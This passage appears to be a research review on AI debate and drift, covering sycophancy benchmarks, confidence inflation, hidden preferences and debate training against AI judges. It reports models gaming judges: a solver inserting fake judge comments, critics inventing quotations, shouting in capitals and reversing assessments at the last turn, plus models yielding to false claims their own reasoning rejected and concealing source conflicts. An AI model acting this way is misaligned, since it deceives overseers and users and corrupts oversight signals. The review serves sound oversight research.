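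| Rising confidence | Only if each entry has a confidence level | Links from each entry to its reasons |

### How many turns does it take?

Most of the measurements concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user instead of telling the truth. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced two measures, the turn at which a model first abandons the expected position and the number of times it reverses itself. Its dialogues lasted five turns, and the user's messages followed strategies chosen in advance.

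*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the script with a language model playing a stubborn user. For up to 25 turns, this user held to a false belief, such as that stoplights detect cars by their weight, and responded to what the tested model had just said. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. One hundred of the starting questions contained a factual mistake, and another hundred contained a stereotype.

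| Model | Factual mistakes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

On factual questions, a test that stopped after five turns would have missed roughly half the collapses. These figures include a few questions that each model got wrong in its first reply, which isn't drift, but excluding them changes each 25-turn rate by at most one percentage point. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

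The simulated user had to bring a new argument every turn, usually a fallacious one, so the models gave in to bad arguments as well as to insistence. DeepSeek collapsed on 50% of the factual questions within five turns against the adaptive user, compared with 20% against the fixed scripts of the earlier benchmark. Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44% of the time, compared with 20% for logical fallacies and 22% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and may have used emotional appeals when the model's replies were already weakening.

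Tang and colleagues also looked for what they call soft caves, in which the model stops stating the correct claim before it asserts the false one. Omitting the claim does not contradict anything the model said earlier, but a commitment store would show that the model is still committed to it. An opponent could then ask the model to confirm or withdraw the claim.

Models don't always yield more when they are pressured over more turns. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that their reasoning was less sycophantic under multi-turn pressure than under single-turn pressure on all but one dataset.

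Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested newer models in less relentless conversations. A simulated user sent five messages and might want, for example, a complaint accusing a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose. The models gave up a supported position under pressure alone in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios on average, with individual models ranging from 14% to 46%. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that a DeepSeek model had failed.

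A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut the average from 33% to 5%. Across every form of sycophancy, including flattery, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. Many of the models also became colder towards users who had shared their feelings, which is a drawback in a chatbot but would hardly bother someone overseeing a debater.

### Opinions, doubts and second thoughts

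A model that keeps its answer under one kind of pressure may change it under another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. They then replayed the conversation, added one line from the user, and asked again. In that line, the user either said they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict or expressed mild doubt about the answer without offering a verdict. The table shows how much each line raised the chance that the model changed its verdict, compared with asking again without the line.

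| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38 points | +5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +26 points | +4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 points | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3 points | +15 points |

Across ten models, how far a model shifted its position when someone stated an opinion barely predicted how far it shifted when someone expressed doubt. Claude Opus 5 did not shift in either case. A developer who tests debaters only against opponents who assert the contrary could therefore miss models that back down when asked, "Are you sure?"

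The ten models were also about 40 points more likely to change their verdict under a stated opinion when their first answers had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 had ten divided cases, and the opinion raised its chance of switching on them by 92 points. But about half of the total effect for the most easily moved models came from cases where their first answers had all agreed, because those cases were much more common.

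### Long conversations

Models can contradict themselves even without pressure. The models that Salla and colleagues tested did so in about half of their sets of answers when they had no help from a solver. Models also do worse at ordinary tasks when the instructions arrive a piece at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that average performance fell from 90% with the full instructions at the start to 65% when the same information came over several turns.

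*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with some newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.22 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. All five models tested lost something, but the best of them lost less than the 25 points reported in 2025. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss in question answering, and letting the models retrieve documents didn't remove it.

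These scores combine several kinds of failure. A model might forget a constraint from the second message, or it might guess the whole answer too early and then stick to that guess, which is the opposite of drift. To test how much the models' earlier replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced each one with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of about 6% of all cases. DeepSeek V3.2, however, did clearly worse without its earlier replies.

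This is awkward for a commitment store, because showing a model its old statements could also lead it to stick with a bad guess. The record should mark guesses separately from assertions, so that a model can drop a guess without a formal retraction.

Coding tests come closer to the lost constraint in the example about f. In *FronTalk* (2026), where models build web pages through a long conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 did well in the early turns and much worse later. Shortening the context helped, but the model still did far better with only one turn. Longer conversations affect some models much less. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants still used earlier evidence correctly as a conversation grew, and found that GPT-5 was nearly stable while smaller open models got considerably worse.

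### Opinions that change along the way

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after a task. After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with a model that disagreed, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. Positions can also change without debate. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political issues after only reading long texts on related topics.

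They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied an opinion, as booking a vegan restaurant might. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. When one model tried to persuade another, stated opinions changed mostly in the first few rounds, but choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on. An overseer who tracked only assertions could therefore miss a growing gap between what an agent says and what it does. One remedy is to record important actions in the commitment store too.

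All of these models date from 2025, so the percentages are poor guides to current systems. They also don't measure drift alone, because the opponents and the texts offered arguments, some of them perhaps good, and many of the questions have no agreed answer.

### Confidence without new support

The chances of two opposing debaters winning must average 50%, whatever arguments they exchange. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models estimated their own chances after each of three rounds, and the average rose from 72.9% after the first to 83.3% after the last. It rose from 50% to 57.1% even when each model was debating a copy of itself and knew its chance of winning was 50%. At least part of this increase must have been unjustified, because no evidence could favor both sides.

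In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where pairs of models debated questions about cause and effect, a model that changed its answer often became more confident, while one that defended its answer lost no confidence. The debates were still useful, because in 577 cases the other model persuaded the first speaker to abandon a wrong answer it had held with more than 90% confidence.

High confidence late in a debate may be a poor guide to accuracy. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that agents' confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with whether they were right (0.10). Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers with 60% to 70% confidence.

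A longer conversation can raise a model's confidence even when it adds no information. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models guess a city from a series of clues, then replaced the latest clue with an uninformative exchange: "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." Qwen 2.5 72B's confidence that its guess was true rose from 52% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 74% to 85%. The other two models' confidence did not rise. When asked instead whether the clues were enough to rule out every other city, three of the four models became less confident. These are old models, but the second question seems better for debates too. Instead of asking A how sure it is that the patch is safe, the judge could ask whether the reasons on record rule out a crash.

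Agents can also become less certain. Over five rounds of a debate about free will, one of Giovannelli and Kent's agents added evidence, revised some claims and retracted others, and the strength of its thesis fell from 0.50 to 0.37. Their system makes agents keep an explicit structure of claims and reasons, which may have helped.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A rational reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of a change from the current belief alone. The score is the slope of a line relating each change in belief to the starting belief, and for a rational reasoner it should be close to zero. Suppose that a model moves on average from 80% to 85% on some questions and from 20% to 15% on others. The change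 goes from -5 points to +5 points as the starting belief goes from 20% to 80%, so the slope is 10/60, or about 0.17.

He et al. found that models often became more confident in what they already believed, and that higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. But a positive slope doesn't prove bad reasoning. A model that starts out too cautious, saying 80% when it is right 95% of the time, should become more confident as it examines the evidence.

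### What a model prefers and what it has said

A model may have an internal preference for one answer, meaning that its calculations already make that answer much more likely than the others. This preference may not match the model's public commitments.

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. They instructed the models to describe any disagreement before answering, but a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In the Pokémon example, it simply answered 1989.

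Assefa and Cho found a pattern of activity inside the model that almost perfectly separated answers based on one document from answers based on the other. Strengthening this pattern raised the share of answers based on the second document from about 52% to 75%, and reversing it lowered the share to 32%. Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different, weaker signal, so a model can choose one document over the other without disclosing that they conflict.

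Models this small probably disclose conflicts far less reliably than current large ones. But the example shows something a commitment store would miss, because the store would record "1989" as an ordinary assertion that contradicts nothing else in it. A rule could require each debater to name the source of a factual claim and any document in the shared evidence that contradicts it. An opponent with the same documents could then point out omissions.

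A preference can also form before the model states it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen model whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each point they calculated how likely the model was to eventually answer yes or no. They counted its preference as settled once one answer had at least 88% of the probability and remained the more likely answer until the verdict. In their main tests, the preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens (words or parts of words) before the answer appeared.

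The answer the model settled on was the one it later gave, whether or not it was true. When the model had to compare two sums, it sometimes settled early on a wrong answer. The measure depends on the exact wordings of "yes" and "no" that the researchers chose, and they don't call what it measures a belief. They tested only one small model on very simple questions.

An internal preference shouldn't count as a commitment, because the other side can't challenge something nobody has said. The secret-choice experiments also showed that some statements have no settled preference behind them. But comparing a model's internal preference with its statements can help explain why a commitment changed. In SPINE, DeepSeek told the user at turn 12 that stoplights use weight sensors. In its written reasoning, it called agreeing a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.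 The correct position still appeared in DeepSeek's reasoning in 83% of its collapses on factual questions, and in half of Claude Sonnet 5's collapses for which reasoning was available. In such cases the model changed its public commitment while the right answer was still available to it, which looks much more like appeasement than persuasion.

### When is a change of mind justified?

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on many tests of yielding, even though it would be useless in an argument. Pulipaka et al. therefore included scenarios in which the user supplies good evidence, such as a verified message from the colleague admitting to missing the deadline on purpose. All eight models always updated on such evidence, with or without the prompt about accuracy. This is encouraging, but in that example the evidence also supports what the user wanted to hear, so agreeing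 was easy.

Even when a challenge gives a model no new reason to change its answer, the model can find one by checking its work. Huang and Zhang tested six models on arithmetic problems with known answers. Under most kinds of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% without pressure. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually didn't recalculate. When a user stated the opposite opinion, it switched in 98% of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counted only changed answers would classify both models as yielding to pressure.

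To tell drift from updating, a study has to rule out several other explanations:

| What else could explain the change? | How to control for it |
|---|---|
| The model never knew the answer | Check its first reply |
| It would have changed its answer anyway | Replay the conversation without the challenge |
| It was undecided from the start | Ask the first question many times and see how often the answers differ |
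| The other side gave a good reason | Test insistence and real evidence separately |
| It corrected a mistake | Use questions with known answers and count changes in each direction |
| The conversation simply got longer | Add turns that contain no information |
| The final question favored one answer | Ask it in several forms |

The replay without a challenge matters because models can change their answers even when nobody has objected. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers this way. The form of the question matters too, because pressure made many models more likely to answer "no" whatever the question was. Asking "Was it wrong?" and asking "Was it acceptable?" could therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

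These tests would not reveal a change in what a model means by "safe", because they compare answers, not definitions. To detect one, a study would have to question copies of the model that had faced different attacks, as in the iceberg example.

A debate rule could require a party that changes its answer to give the reason, whether that reason came from the other side or from its own checking. Written reasons might also make a model less likely to change its answer under pressure. When Huang and Zhang put a full and correct calculation into Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, pressure made it abandon the right answer 4 to 6 points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the reply contained just the result. However, a calculation with a planted error also made the model somewhat less likely to abandon a wrong answer, and a repeat on new problems didn't clearly confirm the benefit for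 right answers.

The judge would still have to read the reason. In one of the arithmetic conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 54 steps and reached the correct side. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

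## What happens when models argue under rules or are trained to win?

In most of the drift experiments, a model faced a user who disagreed or kept pressing it. In a debate, it faces an opponent trying to win, and both the rules and the training can change how it responds. Some researchers have made models argue under the rules of a dialogue game, and others have trained models to persuade a judge, but in separate projects.

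### Debates with commitment stores

Robinson and colleagues ran the fullest trial so far of a dialogue game with language models, using PERSUASIO, a platform they built. It follows Prakken's rules, keeps a commitment store for each speaker and restricts which replies can follow each kind of move. The team ran 192 debates on one British political topic: how far the government should intervene in healthcare, immigration and welfare. One speaker argued from the left and the other from the right.

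Thirteen computer science students and nine model set-ups took part. The set-ups were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions: the model alone, a team of agents that drafted and selected replies, and the same team with a database of political arguments. A debate ended when one speaker conceded the other's opening claim or withdrew their own. If neither happened within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person was debating, it was a draw.

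Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters in two ways. The formal ranking used wins, losses and draws. For the other, crowd workers read pairs of debate excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive, giving 9,702 judgments in total. The two rankings put some debaters in very different places:

| Debater | Rank for perceived persuasiveness | Formal rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and database | 1 | 13 |
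| Grok 3, agents and database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

All nine model set-ups ranked above every student for perceived persuasiveness. On formal wins, a student ranked first and five students were in the top ten, although the paper's text gives the number as six. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sound more persuasive than their arguments deserve.

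Students also took all of the last eight places in the formal ranking. The models ranked better on average (8 against 14 for the students), though the gap was smaller than for perceived persuasiveness (5 against 16).

Chance may explain some of the spread among the students. Two models argued in 144 of the debates, and the other 48 had only 60 places for people. On average, each student took part in fewer than five debates, while each model set-up took part in 36. A couple of lucky results could therefore move a student a long way up the ranking. Robinson and colleagues report no significance tests, and they warn that Mistral Medium's second place is doubtful because it never debated a person.

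### Winning by refusing to concede

A more serious problem is that each model judged for itself whether it had conceded, so a model that never admitted defeat could do no worse than draw.

Suppose two models argue equally badly, but one concedes in 30% of their debates and the other never does. The model that never concedes wins 30% of the debates and draws 70%. The formal ranking counts a draw as half a win, so this model scores 0.65 and its opponent scores 0.35. The ranking therefore partly measures how rarely a model concedes. The students also had a different referee, GPT-4o, which decided whether they had conceded.

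Robinson and colleagues suggest comparing their results with a neutral adjudicator's. This would catch a model that conceded without acknowledging it, but it couldn't make a model concede. Prakken's rule, which determines the current winner from the undefeated moves, would work better when a model won't concede, but someone would have to decide which sentences answered which objections.

### When the rules are only in the prompt

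de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a set of rules called DE, which its designers derived from Mackenzie's DC for teaching students to debate. The prompt described the rules, and the model had to apply them itself. On each turn it wrote down both sides' positions and strategies, and it saw these notes again on later turns.

In early trials, the model sometimes challenged every statement the user made. Hamblin's optional rules would have limited this kind of endless "why?" The original rules also lacked enough detail about conceding. de Wynter and Yuan therefore limited the number of questions and told the model to say "I concede" when it had no argument left.

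People conceded in ten of 28 debates with the version with rules and in one of ten with ordinary ChatGPT. They were also somewhat more satisfied with the version with rules, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT.

These results don't show that the rules improved the arguments. ChatGPT had a different system prompt and didn't write down strategies before replying, and either difference could explain the results. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often annotators chose the person as the winner. In one place, it gives 44% of debates with the rules and 30% without them, but in another it gives 29% and 50%.

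The finding about judges is clearer. de Wynter and Yuan asked people and four language models to assess features of the arguments, such as whether a claim had reasons and whether those reasons were consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the human annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86, but no model's average agreement with them exceeded about 0.3. The people called 24% of the debates draws, compared with only 2% for GPT-4o. These models are now old, and even the people agreed only weakly about who had won. Still, a model that argues fluently may be poor at following the structure of an argument, which is part of judging.

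*Elenchus* (2026) also puts the rules of a dialogue game in a prompt, which is 786 lines long. An AI agent questions a person about their views and keeps a public record of their commitments, denials and any tensions between them. Having the agent keep the record is convenient when the person wants help building a knowledge base, but in a competitive debate it would let one side keep the record for both.

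### Rules that force a revision

Giovannelli and Kent go further by making agents revise their positions when they lose a point. Each agent states its position as a numbered set of definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence and claims, each with a strength from 0 to 1. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. An opponent attacks part of the position, using one of a fixed list of attack types.
2. The defender must refute the attack, concede it or defer.
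3. A separate adjudicator decides whether the attack succeeded, failed or remains unresolved.
4. If the attack succeeded, the defender must weaken its position in at least one place. If it is unresolved, the defender must record an uncertainty.
5. The program lowers the strength of anything that depended on a weakened item, since no item may be stronger than the weakest thing it rests on.

The last step resembles the rule that removes whatever depended on "every caller checks", except that it can weaken a claim without removing it.

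The scoring also gives an agent a reason to retract. Under the default settings, the strength of its main position is the average strength of its n remaining claims, multiplied by n/(n + 1). The numbers in this table are invented, but the calculation follows that formula:

| The agent's claims | Strength of its position |
|---|---|
| Three claims of 0.8 | 0.60 |
| A successful attack lowers one of them to 0.2 | 0.45 |
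| The agent retracts the damaged claim | 0.53 |
| Ten claims of 0.7 | 0.64 |

After the attack, the agent does better by abandoning the damaged claim than by keeping it. PERSUASIO does not provide this incentive. But the formula also rewards padding, because ten mediocre claims score higher than three good ones. Gordon and Walton's rule that only the strongest argument counts would prevent this, but it would also remove the incentive to drop a weak argument.

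In the main experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini played every agent and the adjudicator. An empiricist and a believer in the supernatural argued about whether free will exists. The empiricist dominated when the adjudicator scored the arguments on logic alone or on logic and ethics together. When it scored them only on ethics, the believer dominated with similar arguments. With the rules for revising commitments unchanged, the adjudicator's standard largely determined the outcome. The question has no agreed answer, so the experiment couldn't test whether the rules led to the truth.

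### Training against an AI judge

Debates about free will and politics can show how models behave under rules, but measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, used competition-style mathematics problems to study reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores by exploiting its judge's mistakes. This is also called "judge hacking" when the reward comes from a judge.

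A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved the problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that saw the solution and argued that it was wrong. Training changed the debaters but not the judge, which gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

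| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the other two methods (about 45%), a modest improvement. More usefully, accuracy stayed close to its highest level after peaking when there was a critic, whereas without one it fell while the reward kept rising. Developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is much safer to use.

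In the version without a critic, the solver learned the crude but effective trick of inserting comments in its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver did not learn to do this when it faced a real critic.

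Structure alone didn't help. When Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps with length limits but gave it no opponent, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. They suspect that formatting distracted the model from the mathematics. The same could happen to debaters who have to number their claims, although labels might be more useful when an opponent can refer to them.

### The critic also learned to fool the judge

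In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on nearly every problem. The judge tended to favor longer text, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In a post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed without a limit. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capitals, and told the judge it must reject a solution because of some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

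The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but this didn't keep it honest. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack. An instruction to respect earlier commitments would probably fail the same way unless breaking them reduced the model's reward.

The problem was worse with a judge that had no private reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and no reply. But the solver began writing in capitals and accusing the critic. With the stronger judge, a reply gave no advantage in preliminary tests. Elasky and colleagues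 found much the same without training.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not especially worried about a lying critic, because developers would use only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the facts. A dishonest critic can be useful if it forces the solver to write solutions that withstand attack. But false criticism can also deny a correct solution its reward, and a critic that wins through forceful rhetoric has less reason to find real mistakes.

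A critic that can recognize a correct solution may still fail to persuade a judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made only slow progress in persuading the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent. The judge's task was also harder than spotting a bad step. A flawed solution can still have the right final answer, so the judge may have had to solve the problem itself.

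Barnes and colleagues had worried that cross-examination of copies might lead debaters to cycle endlessly through strategies. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling when they matched earlier and later versions of the debaters, but their debates did not include this kind of cross-examination.

### Praise followed by an attack

Kenton and colleagues contrast their study with a concurrent one, in which another team trained an open Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. The solver also became more accurate in that study, but the judge became worse at recognizing correct solutions because the critic learned to make harsh, baseless criticisms.

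In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to say in its first turn that a solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The debate rules were meant to prevent this kind of last-turn objection, and here the critic also contradicted its own earlier assessment. The results came from single training runs, but they show that a critic can learn the tactic without anyone suggesting it.

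Untrained critics don't necessarily cause the same errors. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions at a rate 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy, and rejected right solutions about as often. A protocol that looks safe with untrained critics could therefore stop working once training rewards them for every rejection.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

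Training a large model is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a cheaper substitute. It generated up to 50 solutions to a problem and estimated what would happen if the solver drew 10 or 20 and submitted the one the judge liked best. It could also choose the critique that most damaged the solution. This method tests how debaters would exploit a judge, and it leaves the models unchanged.

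The debaters were mostly copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller open models as judges. On programming problems, selecting for the judge's preference made solutions more likely to win but less likely to be right. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques produced no clear further gain. This seems to conflict with preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The results may differ because choosing among 50 solutions can find only tricks already among them, while training can gradually teach a solver to impersonate the judge. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main experiment and couldn't rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

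The untrained critics also couldn't reason privately, so they often announced several supposed flaws and dismissed them before finding a real one. By then the judge had become suspicious. A record marking the false objections as withdrawn might have focused the judge on the real one, but letting the critic think before speaking would be simpler.

### Human judges and persuasive style

Human judges may resist some of these tricks but have other weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people on AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or rely on first impressions.

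Across all four techniques, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. A side with an even chance of winning would therefore win about 59% of the time. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which worked best.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and swayed none the other way, so their result is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary jargon or verbosity. It is more relevant to debaters that search for whatever sways a judge, as training encourages them to do.

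Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side with the manipulated speeches. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the manipulation may have made them less likely to choose that side, or they may have been more careful readers.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. This is weak evidence that speaking first is an advantage, because the order was fixed for each story. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two mysteries where it spoke first may just have been easier.

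### Which failures would a commitment rule catch?

Some of the observed tricks depend on misrepresenting earlier statements, which a commitment store records. Others rely on presentation or on false statements that are new to the record.

| Failure | Would a commitment rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| The critic invents a quotation | Yes, if software compares quotations with the transcript |
| The critic approves a solution, then condemns it at the end | Yes, if the rules require a retraction with a reason and allow a reply |
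| A debater attacks something the other side never said | Usually, if the record is accurate |
| The solver writes comments in the judge's voice | No, but a list of permitted moves could exclude them |
| The critic quibbles about the wording of a problem | Only if the parties fixed the definitions beforehand |
| The critic invents an arithmetic error | No, the judge has to check the calculation |
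| A debater refuses to admit defeat | No, but it could lose for leaving an objection unanswered |
| A debater uses capitals, jargon or excessive length | No, if the judge still reads the original speeches |

A judge who read only plain entries from the record wouldn't see the capitals. The protocol could also limit the number of claims a critic makes instead of the number of words, which might let the critic explain itself at greater length. But a critic could then learn to exploit the tracker's errors instead of the judge's.

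No experiment has isolated the effect of commitment rules on a judge's accuracy. PERSUASIO used commitment stores in every debate, and its political topic had no right answer. De Wynter and Yuan included a comparison without formal rules, but it differed in other ways too, and their topics were matters of opinion. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy but kept no record of commitments. The closest evidence is still the 2018 game with handwritten digits, which didn't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of giving the judge an easier task.

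A direct test would give the same judges the same debates with and without a commitment record, on questions with known answers. Researchers would then have to train debaters under each set of rules, because a record that helps judges when debaters are untrained may help less once debaters learn to get around it.
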